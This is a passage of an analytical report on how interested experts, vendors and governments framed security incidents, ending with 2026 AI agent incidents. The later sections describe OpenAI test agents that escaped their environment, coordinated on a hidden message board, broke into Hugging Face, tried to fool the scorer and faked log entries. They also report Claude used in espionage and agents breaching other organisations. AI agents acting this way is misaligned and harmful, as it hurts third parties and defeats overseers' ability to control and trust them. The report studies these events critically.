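Medicine has the best evidence on whether interested experts produce slanted findings, because thousands of studies have tested drugs and devices with and without company money. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies with independent ones. The risk ratio was 1.27, which means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies would.

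| Outcome | Risk ratio, company-funded against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

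The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be useful. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

Companies may pay for trials of products that already look promising, which could explain their better results in the first row of the table. It would not explain why company-funded researchers' conclusions matched their own results less often. The companies' methods were no worse by the usual checks, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. A reader who checks only the methods could therefore miss the bias.

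Strict methods seem to limit slant. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025), Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues pooled medical reviews from 1998 to 2023. Among observational studies, which compare patients without assigning their treatment, the odds of a significant result that benefited the sponsor were 22.4 times higher with industry money. The difference was much smaller in randomised trials. Vendors' incident reports have no control group and no plan published in advance, which makes them more like observational studies. This is a reason to expect more slant in them than in drug trials, at least in claims about causes and remedies. These gaps matter less for claims others can check directly, such as FireEye's discovery of malicious code in the Orion update.

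Most of the paper by Barrios and colleagues is about how readers respond to conflicts of interest. They described findings in economics and other sciences to economists and a representative sample of Americans, asked how much each person believed them, and then revealed a conflict. Trust fell by 28 percent on average. The size of a payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37 percent and a $1 million fee by 44 percent. Control of the data mattered more, with trust falling by 52 percent if a company had supplied the data and kept the right to review the results, but rising by 12 percent if it had given up that right. Security vendors usually own the data they cite and decide what to publish, which is the arrangement these readers trusted least.

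People can easily say that a conflict reduces their trust when a survey has just pointed it out. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested what experts do in their ordinary work. Between 2014 and 2018, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts submitted to the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The researchers randomly chose which reviewers would see the authors' disclosures. On a scale of 1 to 5, reviewers who saw them gave an average score of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70. Even for manuscripts whose authors had conflicts, the scores were 2.96 with disclosure and 2.85 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

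The reviewers had said that conflicts were important and that knowing about them would affect their judgment. Most strongly believed they could correct for the bias, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), an announcement from one of the universities involved, suggests that the reviewers lacked guidelines for using the information. Similarly, a legislator's adviser who learns that a witness sells firewalls knows to discount the testimony somewhat, but not by how much.

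Other medical experts do seem to discount work when its authors have a conflict of interest. Leuz et al. (2023), in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, studied which new articles experts recommended to family doctors. Disclosing a conflict made an article 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to be recommended. When a change in a journal's policy revealed an author's conflict, other researchers also cited that author's earlier work less. Experts may find it easier to discount an article when they have plenty of others to recommend than when they have to grade one manuscript. Officials responding to an incident often have only one detailed report, so they may behave more like the journal's reviewers.

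### Defence ties in the Syria debate

Audiences can allow for an expert's conflict of interest only if they know about it. In August and September 2013, the United States was considering missile strikes on Syria over its government's use of chemical weapons. In *Conflicts of interest in the Syria debate*, a report from the nonprofit Public Accountability Initiative, Armstrong, Yax and Connor (2013) identified 22 commentators with current ties to defence contractors or to related investment and consulting firms. They counted 111 appearances by these people as television guests, opinion writers or quoted experts. News outlets attempted to disclose the ties in only 13 of those appearances (12 percent). CNN did so in 7 of 37 appearances and Fox News in none of 23.

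Stephen Hadley, for example, argued for a strike on several channels and in the *Washington Post*, where audiences knew him as a former national security adviser. He was also a director of Raytheon, which makes the Tomahawk missiles that the United States was likely to use. Raytheon paid him $128,500 a year in cash, and he owned about $890,000 of its shares. One CNN presenter mentioned his consulting firm, but not Raytheon.

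The count covers only people with ties, so it does not measure the share of all commentators who had a conflict. It also includes some weak cases, such as consultants who kept their client lists secret and might have had no defence clients. Most of the 22 supported military action, but several did not, and Robert Scales, a Fox News analyst with a consulting firm, opposed it outright. Many were retired generals or officials who might have held the same views without the directorships. The Public Accountability Initiative campaigns against corporate influence and so had a reason to produce a high count, though it published the names and ties so that others could check them.

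There is some evidence that interested commentary reached decision-makers. Secretary of State John Kerry and Senator John McCain both cited an article by Elizabeth O'Bagy in congressional hearings. She worked at the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank whose corporate supporters included Raytheon and General Dynamics. Armstrong wrote in *War and Peace* that a think tank's openness about its funding had no effect on its influence in the debate. Although officials cited such commentary, the strikes did not happen that year. The full Congress never voted on them, and Russia brokered a deal under which Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

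Security vendors are usually easier to identify. All nine executives quoted by Information Security Buzz after WannaCry appeared under their companies' names, so the 12 percent figure probably overstates how often readers of security news lack this information. It applies better to former officials who comment on cyberattacks while working as consultants or company directors.

### Staff, experience and familiar advisers

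Unlike the students in the coin experiment, ministers, legislators and large security buyers have staff who can check claims, and they deal with the same experts for years. Cain thought that experienced repeat customers, including managers in government agencies, might know how far to discount biased advice. His house experiment gave little support to this idea. Estimators kept the same adviser and learned the true price after the second and third houses, but this did not reduce the harm from disclosure. Two rounds of feedback are very few, but officials often get less, because no one may ever find out what a breach cost or whether a product would have stopped it.

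Experience also helps the adviser, since a security vendor makes its case to thousands of customers, while a hospital may suffer one serious attack in ten years. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect, and found that compulsory disclosure could still make matters worse. They suggest that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Security companies compete, but the SolarWinds hearing showed that competitors may agree on an account that suits them all.

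Long relationships can weaken scepticism. Sah describes a randomised trial of about 1,900 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, in which the hospital wrote to patients before their appointments if their doctor received $20,000 or more from industry. Afterwards, 57 percent of those who got the letter knew about the payments. Patients who got the letter trusted their doctors as much as the other patients did and were no more likely to miss or cancel appointments. Sah thinks that patients wanted to go on trusting their own doctor, partly because finding another is hard when they are ill. An agency that depends on Microsoft for its email is in a similar position.

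Expertise does not reliably solve this problem either. Barrios and colleagues found that learning of a conflict of interest generally reduced experts' trust less than other people's. Economists who study competition were more forgiving than financial economists when an expert witness in a similar case wrote an antitrust paper, but harsher when a financial consultant wrote a paper on a trading strategy. Technical staff who advise a minister on a breach may be similarly forgiving of security companies, particularly if they used to work for one.

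Staff are most useful when they can check a claim without relying on the person who made it. The estimators, who saw the jar for only ten seconds, had almost nothing to check the advice against. Senator Wyden's office was able to ask CISA what had happened on networks that blocked outgoing connections, and CISA answered from its own observations. Few buyers can get such an answer in the week after an attack, when many of them decide what to buy.

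## Who explained the first AI agent incidents, and how

AI agent incidents are even harder for outsiders to check than ordinary breaches, because the developer often has the only logs. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each attack.

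Several security researchers complained that nobody else could check Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, whose advice had helped responders during WannaCry, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses, for other organisations to look for on their own networks. FireEye had published such traces when it disclosed the SolarWinds attack. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group, a security firm, doubted that attackers could get much better results from AI models than everyone else did. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told an alarmed senator that companies were using dubious studies to get governments to regulate open models out of existence. LeCun had a stake in the argument too, because Meta offered models for anyone to download.

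Anthropic admitted, against its own interest, that criminals had misused its product and that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, which made an AI attacker look less formidable. But it also urged defenders to use AI, which it sells. Within a day or so, it corrected one striking detail, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The critics showed that the 80 to 90 percent estimate depends on Anthropic's word, but they had no evidence that it was wrong.

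### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two companies had records of the next major incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Some of its agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. No person had told them to. They took some private data, passwords and access keys before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

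Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most ran on a research model that the company had never released. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test.

The table lists the main explanations that followed. An open-weight model is one anyone can download and run on their own computers. METR and Redwood Research are nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models.

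| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Explanation | What the speaker stood to gain or lose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent attacked, and commercial models' safety filters hindered the defence | Reputation as the victim; its platform hosts open-weight models | A capable model that defenders run themselves |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Models went to extremes to pass a test | Liability, reputation, sales of security models | Tighter controls on testing; wider use of its models by defenders |
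| 22 July | Presidio, a technology reseller | Companies can't see or control what their AI is doing | Sales | Monitoring and access controls |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at the Black Hat security conference | A "watershed moment" for computer security | As above | More monitoring of agents |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A "warning shot" for OpenAI and the world | As above | Stronger safeguards, and slower progress where necessary |
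| 26 August | METR and Redwood | Agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system | Access to developers, standing, donations | Shared rules and independent investigations |

### Open models, trusted access and monitoring

Hugging Face's most influential claim was that the safety filters on commercial AI models had blocked its investigation. The company had first tried using these models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and advised other defenders to have a similar model ready. Fortune (2026) reported that this part of the announcement got more attention than the attack.

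Security vendors repeated the point. Vectra AI, which sells attack-detection products, wrote that the filters had locked out the defenders and not the attacker. An executive at Cequence Security made much the same argument in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*. Both relied on Hugging Face's post, so their agreement adds almost no evidence. Hugging Face saw the refusals first-hand, but said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

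OpenAI had a different solution to the same problem. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders models with fewer restrictions, and encouraged others to apply. Either remedy would probably have let the investigators read their logs. Each company recommended the remedy that suited its business and said little about its drawback. Attackers can also download open-weight models, and a trusted access programme lets the developer decide who gets help.

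Presidio's Chris Cagnazzi was unusually frank about the commercial benefit of such incidents. He told Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, that they make many clients feel they have to act at once and create "a tremendous amount of opportunity". Shaul Eyal, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, also told investors that the incident would increase demand for security. Cagnazzi wanted companies to monitor their own AI agents better. OpenAI needed to do this, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, which was attacked by another company's agents. Most of Presidio's potential customers are more likely to be in Hugging Face's position than to be testing models with reduced safeguards.

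The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a longer account, *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), on 27 July. The post-mortem calls the break-in the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack and advertises that hundreds of security chiefs reviewed the text. The reviewers' experience may have improved the advice, but they could not have known much about the agents because neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had yet published a full technical report.

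### "Watershed moment" and "warning shot"

OpenAI presented the incident as part of a wider trend. Its researcher Eric Wallace said at Black Hat that fully automated attacks "are real now", according to SiliconANGLE's *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge* (2026). Three weeks later the company wrote that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable.

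That may well be true, and it matters to anyone who defends a network. It also presents one company's failure as a problem for every company. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards were inadequate went against its interests, since it could encourage lawsuits. Its description of the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" could help it sell its security models to defenders. The admission therefore deserves more weight, although Hugging Face's records support both statements.

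Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, used the same phrase in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. She had seen the agents' records herself, so she was not just repeating what others had said. She had also worked on AI risk for years and had a professional interest in people taking it seriously.

Some commentators questioned whether the danger was new, though their argument if anything makes it look greater. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that the incidents should not have surprised people, because earlier intrusions had already shown what AI could do. It cites a May report by Dragos, an industrial security company, on a breach of a Mexican water utility in which Claude had done most of the technical work. According to Dragos, Claude had picked out the systems that control physical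 equipment as a target without the attackers asking it to.

Another critic, the blog flyingpenguin, pointed out that the agents had combined unknown software flaws with passwords already leaked online. Microsoft's Brad Smith had similarly called the SolarWinds attack both sophisticated and ordinary. A commentator who mentioned only the sophisticated methods in either case would have left out the cheaper precautions against the ordinary ones.

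### Six days inside OpenAI

Three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood, examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and reported gaps in it. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

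OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all supposedly isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios later overstated the number, writing that "thousands" had collaborated. The investigators looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they expected it to help the group.

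The investigators' most important finding was that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had problems that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any problem without solving it. But they expected the scorer to check how they had got the answer and fail them for cheating, so they spent most of their effort on ways to fool it.

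The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer, so they could have submitted it and passed. In an interview for *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026), Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage.

The remedy depends on why the agents attacked. If they had done so only to get the answers, OpenAI could have hidden the answers better or removed the impossible problems. Agents that will attack another company to conceal their cheating are a more general problem. Cotra called relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle" and wanted developers and governments to agree on rules and enforce them evenly. The Decoder reported that METR had also called for independent investigators to have deep access after such incidents. METR is one of the few organisations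 that could do that work, so it too recommended something it could supply.

### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from its last week. That left out the first message boards, which agents had created during training in May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The terms also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response. The investigators were therefore well placed to say what the agents did to Hugging Face, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

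The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI models to search it. One of these was GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". Cotra did not believe the model had deceived them, but told Sabin that they had no way to confirm this.

Some of the records were also unreliable. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had faked while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. All the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests, but better fakes would have been harder to spot. Their search tools also missed several cases that the investigators found by other means.

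These problems affect some findings more than others. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are rounded counts from a large set of messages, so a few missed or faked entries would hardly change them. The estimate that at least 20 percent of agents were interested in altering their records is much less certain, since looser definitions gave about 50 percent. The conclusion about motive falls between these because it depends on reading the agents' reasoning, but the same pattern appeared in many transcripts and in the agents' messages to one another.

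METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. They stated that any removal important to their conclusions was noted in the public report.

They also disclosed a less obvious conflict in a footnote. METR depends on good relations with developers, and its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They admitted that this worry had influenced judgment calls in drafting and editing, but stood by their findings. The disclosure is more useful than most because it shows the likely direction of the bias. Readers have reason to suspect that the wording is too gentle on OpenAI, but less reason to doubt the counts.

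### Which early claims changed

| Early claim | What later emerged | Who supplied the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The models broke in to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 21 July) | Agents could already produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer | METR and Redwood |
| OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally (OpenAI, 21 July) | The alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack | OpenAI |
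| One of the models was a "pre-release" model (OpenAI, 21 July) | It was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | OpenAI |
| The attacker used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model (Hugging Face, 16 July) | The agents ran on OpenAI's models, mostly the internal prototype | OpenAI |

The investigators corrected only the first of these claims, but it was the one most people had heard. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the media had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. In its post of 26 August, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver", while agreeing that many agents kept attacking after they had the right answer because of how they thought the scorer worked. The two accounts are partly compatible, because at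 least one agent had been searching another company's systems for solutions on 9 July, before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's first statement about detection was accurate but left out the most embarrassing part. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had exposed OpenAI's data, unaware that its own agents were the attackers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the company's full technical report, which showed that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. One team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in July did not know about that discovery.

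This timeline supports a less dramatic explanation. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises security chiefs, emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. On this account, the incident was partly a familiar case of a company not acting on its own warnings. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the facts behind it, although Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives had been pressing the company for details since July. OpenAI promised a technical report on 24 July, three days after its first statement.

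### The open letter of 27 August

The day after these reports came out, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months and names hospitals and water treatment plants among the services at risk. The letter contains no data and does not mention Hugging Face, though Hugging Face signed it. It had 116 signatories at first, according to OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’*, and more than 200 by 1 September.

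flyingpenguin identified 108 of the original 116. Sorting those by their main business gives the following totals.

| Group | Signatories | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security sellers | 43 | 40% | CrowdStrike, Okta, Tenable |
| Buyers | 26 | 24% | Citi, General Motors, Visa |
| Other technology suppliers | 16 | 15% | AMD, Oracle, SAP |
| AI developers | 13 | 12% | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
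| Consultants | 9 | 8% | Accenture, KPMG, PwC |
| Nonprofits | 1 | 1% | Center for Internet Security |

Some companies could go in two groups. Microsoft, for example, counts here as an AI developer but also sells security. The AI developers also include small firms that build tools on other companies' models. Even so, AI developers, security sellers and consultants make up 65 of the 108 identified signatories, or 60 percent. If all eight unidentified signatories were buyers, the share would still be 56 percent.

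At least one nonprofit signed the letter. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists the Center for Internet Security, the only nonprofit that flyingpenguin could verify. The center runs a service that shares threat information with state and local governments, and CISA ended its funding agreement for that service in September 2025. The letter's request for public money for cyber defence would serve the center's interests, so a nonprofit's signature is not necessarily disinterested.

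flyingpenguin's stronger point is that none of the 108 is a hospital, a water utility or a government body, although the letter is largely about helping them. The blog goes too far when it says that nobody from the sectors at risk signed. The letter also names the infrastructure that powers the internet, and Lumen and Deutsche Telekom, which run large networks, both signed. Nor does a missing name show that an organisation refused, since OpenAI may never have asked it. The blog has a remedy of its own to promote, an open-source tool called Wirken.

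The next table matches the letter's main requests to the organisations that would probably supply them.

| Request | Likely supplier |
|---|---|
| Use cheaper AI models widely and the most advanced ones for the hardest problems | AI developers |
| Test defences continuously against advanced AI | AI developers and security sellers |
| Upgrade or replace old systems | Technology suppliers and consultants |
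| Give hospitals, water utilities and local governments AI defences and hands-on support | Security sellers, consultants and AI developers, partly with public money |
| Expand trusted access programmes | OpenAI and Anthropic, which run such programmes |
| Make AI agents traceable and accountable | AI developers, and companies that manage logins, such as Okta |
| Fix dangerous settings and remove unnecessary permissions | Mostly each organisation's own staff |
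| Impose costs on attackers | Governments |

Signatories could supply what six of the eight requests call for, often for a fee. A rural hospital probably does need outside help, and the companies able to give it mostly sell it, so this overlap does not make the requests bad. Some requests would also cost the signatories money. The letter asks AI companies for "significant funding" and free-standing support for poorer organisations, and asks security companies to share what they know about threats.

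But the signatories set no deadlines or amounts. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reports that OpenAI made three separate commitments, including subsidised access to its Daybreak security models for public bodies, nonprofits and others. The subsidies would help organisations that can't pay full price, and would also get them used to OpenAI's products, much as Microsoft's free upgrades after SolarWinds got federal agencies used to Microsoft's.

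The 26 buyers would be paying for the extra security spending they called for, so their support is better evidence than another vendor's, but only slightly, because signing committed them to nothing. Buyers who already had access to OpenAI's restricted models were divided. Of the 17 organisations that OpenAI had named as participants in April, nine signed. Six of the eight that did not were financial firms, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. iVerify, a security company in the same programme, did not sign either, which contradicts flyingpenguin's conclusion that only the sellers were unanimous.

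### Was the letter's warning sound?

Other evidence gives the warning some support. According to SiliconANGLE, three US agencies reported on 18 August that attackers were using AI-written scripts against industrial controllers. *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense* (Otto, 2026) quotes Sam Rubin of Palo Alto Networks describing a "generational shift", which he said the company had seen both in its own tests of AI models and in real attacks. The company signed the letter and sells AI defences, and readers could not inspect its tests.

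Commentators also cited a figure from CrowdStrike, another signatory, and its meaning changed as they repeated it. SiliconANGLE reported that attackers had begun using 88 percent of newly published exploits, meaning working demonstrations of an attack, within 48 hours. Rob Smith's CyberScoop opinion article *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026) reported that 88 percent of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on flaws with a published exploit came within 48 hours. The first version implies that attackers use nearly every exploit, while the second could be true even if they ignore most of them, and neither shows that AI caused the speed.

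Rob Smith thought the letter's diagnosis was correct but that buyers should still be wary, because many of the companies giving the warning were selling the remedy "into the same budget cycle". He suggested holding them to the letter's sentence asking security companies to measure how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. A hospital could ask a vendor for those measurements before renewing a contract. Sophos was already promoting the fact that it had signed the letter on its own website, in Peterson's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

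John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells security for industrial equipment and connected devices, was harsher. He told SiliconANGLE that an AI developer warning of disaster while releasing more capable models was "kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers". He accepted the technical premise but objected mainly that factories and utilities repair their systems far too slowly for defenders to have the advantage promised in the letter. Slow repairs are the problem that Viakoo's customers have, but the objection is plausible, since hospitals had scanners during WannaCry that only the suppliers could update.

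## Predictions from the earlier cases, checked against 2026

WannaCry, SolarWinds and Log4j suggest six predictions about how interested experts and governments behave after a security failure. We can check them against the AI agent incidents of 2026, the best known of which was the break-in at Hugging Face. In another incident, in June, an OpenAI agent took information from an Australian government website. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests.

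| Prediction | Support in the earlier cases | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early claims about severity outrun the facts | All three | Not borne out |
| Speakers propose remedies they can supply | All three | Borne out |
| Blame moves away from the speaker | WannaCry and SolarWinds, less clearly Log4j | Not borne out |
| The party with the data writes the first authoritative account | SolarWinds, partly WannaCry | Borne out |
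| Spending moves before rules do | WannaCry and SolarWinds, mixed for Log4j | Too early |
| Binding rules mostly adopt older drafts, and governments later trim them | Older drafts in all three, trimming mainly after SolarWinds | Too early |

### Early claims about severity

After WannaCry, the head of Kryptos Logic gave Congress a much higher count of affected computers than his firm had published. One early estimate put the SolarWinds clean-up at $100 billion, which is hard to believe. Tenable expected severe damage from Log4j within a month, but seven months later the Cyber Safety Review Board could not find it.

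The first accounts of the Hugging Face break-in made it look smaller than it was. In July, the public knew that OpenAI's models had gone too far in a test. People did not learn until 26 August that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that OpenAI had missed warning signs since May. The Australian breach went unreported for longer. The agent took the information on 18 June, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

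Most of the inflated claims in the earlier cases came from companies that sold protection, but the first full account in 2026 came from the company responsible. A better prediction might be that early claims err in whichever direction suits the speaker. This fits all the cases only because it was written after them, so it needs to be tested on a new incident. OpenAI's leaders also may not have known the full extent of the incident in July.

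Some later claims did go beyond the evidence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote in September that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt that agents could wreak havoc on the country's computer systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The incidents showed that agents could break into other organisations' computers without being told to, but the break-ins did not cause havoc.

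The open letter of 27 August predicted far more widespread attacks in the coming months. Three months is too short to judge that forecast, and the letter did not say how many attacks would count as "far more".

### Remedies the speaker could supply

Backup companies recommended backups after WannaCry, Microsoft recommended its own cloud services after SolarWinds, and Palo Alto Networks recommended zero trust after Log4j. In 2026, six of the open letter's eight main requests were for things its signatories could supply. Hugging Face recommended open-weight models, OpenAI recommended its programme for approved defenders, and METR recommended independent investigations.

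The best counterexample is OpenAI's support for compulsory audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that on 15 September Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make the largest AI companies submit their models to outside auditors. OpenAI had supported state laws before, but never a federal requirement of this kind.

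An audit costs the audited company money and may embarrass it, so the endorsement partly goes against OpenAI's interest. But the bill could also help OpenAI because, as introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in audits, risk disclosure and incident reporting, and one federal rule is easier to follow than many state ones. Lehane endorsed only parts of the bill, though, so his support for audits does not show that OpenAI wanted the limits on states.

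Campaigners fit the prediction less closely. On 16 September, 20 groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for binding standards set by government, compulsory independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. Most of these groups would get a law they favour but would not make sales from it.

This prediction was always likely to succeed because people recommend what they know, and a company that makes login keys probably believes in them. The prediction would be more interesting if disinterested experts, asked about the same incident, consistently recommended something else. CISA's answer about firewalls after SolarWinds gave some evidence of this, but nobody has made the comparison for 2026.

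### Who took the blame

After WannaCry, Microsoft blamed the NSA for hoarding software flaws, and Sophos pointed to hospitals' budgets. The four companies that testified about SolarWinds all stressed the skill of a foreign state. These cases suggest that OpenAI would blame the designers of the test or weak security at Hugging Face.

OpenAI mostly blamed itself, admitting in August that its safeguards had been inadequate. In September it apologised to Australia for the breach and its slow response, saying "We also should have handled our response better", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then apologised to members of the Australian Parliament, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. These admissions carried a legal risk.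 California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

But OpenAI had few alternatives, because no foreign agency had directed the agents and Hugging Face had its own records of the attack. The apologies are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do if criminals had directed the agents. OpenAI also spread some of the responsibility by writing that many other developers' models would soon be as capable.

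The Australian government's conduct fits the prediction better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long to report the breach. But Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that revealed delays within the government too.

The prime minister's department then ran a review with several other bodies, including Services Australia, the agency whose website the agent had entered. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The public therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers were frank about officials' mistakes.

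### Who wrote the first authoritative account

In the SolarWinds case, FireEye had the evidence and wrote the account that everyone else relied on. After WannaCry, the press spread a mistaken story about Windows XP until Kaspersky and Kryptos Logic corrected it from their own data. No single organisation had all the records for Log4j, so an official board had to assemble an account from many incomplete records.

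In 2026 Hugging Face published first, using its own records, but could not identify the attacker. OpenAI could, and the outside investigators from METR and Redwood worked almost entirely from OpenAI's files.

Governments also depended on OpenAI for information about the attack. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September and asked Altman for details. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. A company spokesperson replied to both inquiries that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, but the senators had asked for more than the company had chosen to publish.

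European officials were in a similar position. The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, and it was still assessing the replies in early December. Australia learned of its own breach from OpenAI.

California's lawsuit may eventually produce a fuller account, because a court can order a company to hand over documents. That could take years, as it did after the RSA break-in.

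### Share prices and sales

Spending came before new rules in two of the earlier cases. Congress gave CISA extra money two months before President Biden's order on SolarWinds, and the NHS was spending on security before the health department gained new powers over hospitals. Log4j only partly fits this pattern. Organisations spent heavily on emergency repairs at once, but Congress passed a reporting law two months before companies pledged money to open-source projects.

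On 27 August 2026, the day OpenAI published the open letter, CrowdStrike's shares rose by nearly 18 percent and Okta's by 26 percent in early trading, according to *AI越强，黑客越凶？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Palo Alto Networks and SailPoint gained more than 10 percent. CrowdStrike and Okta had both signed the letter, so they may appear to have profited from the warning.

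Other news is a more ordinary explanation. Both companies had just reported better results than Wall Street expected and raised their forecasts, and OpenAI and METR had published their reports on the Hugging Face attack the day before. An event study could not separate the letter's effect from the effects of this other news.

Software shares generally rose that day. StockStory's investor newsletter *ServiceNow, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Asana, and Elastic Shares Skyrocket* (2026) attributes this to strong results that eased fears of AI replacing ordinary software. Newsletters often guess at why prices move, but a warning about hackers does not obviously explain why shares rose in Asana, which sells project management tools.

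The sales figures do not show a response to the Hugging Face attack either. Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, said that new products accounted for nearly a third of the value of its orders in the quarter that ended on 31 July. Hugging Face announced the attack only about two weeks before the quarter ended, so most of those sales must have come earlier.

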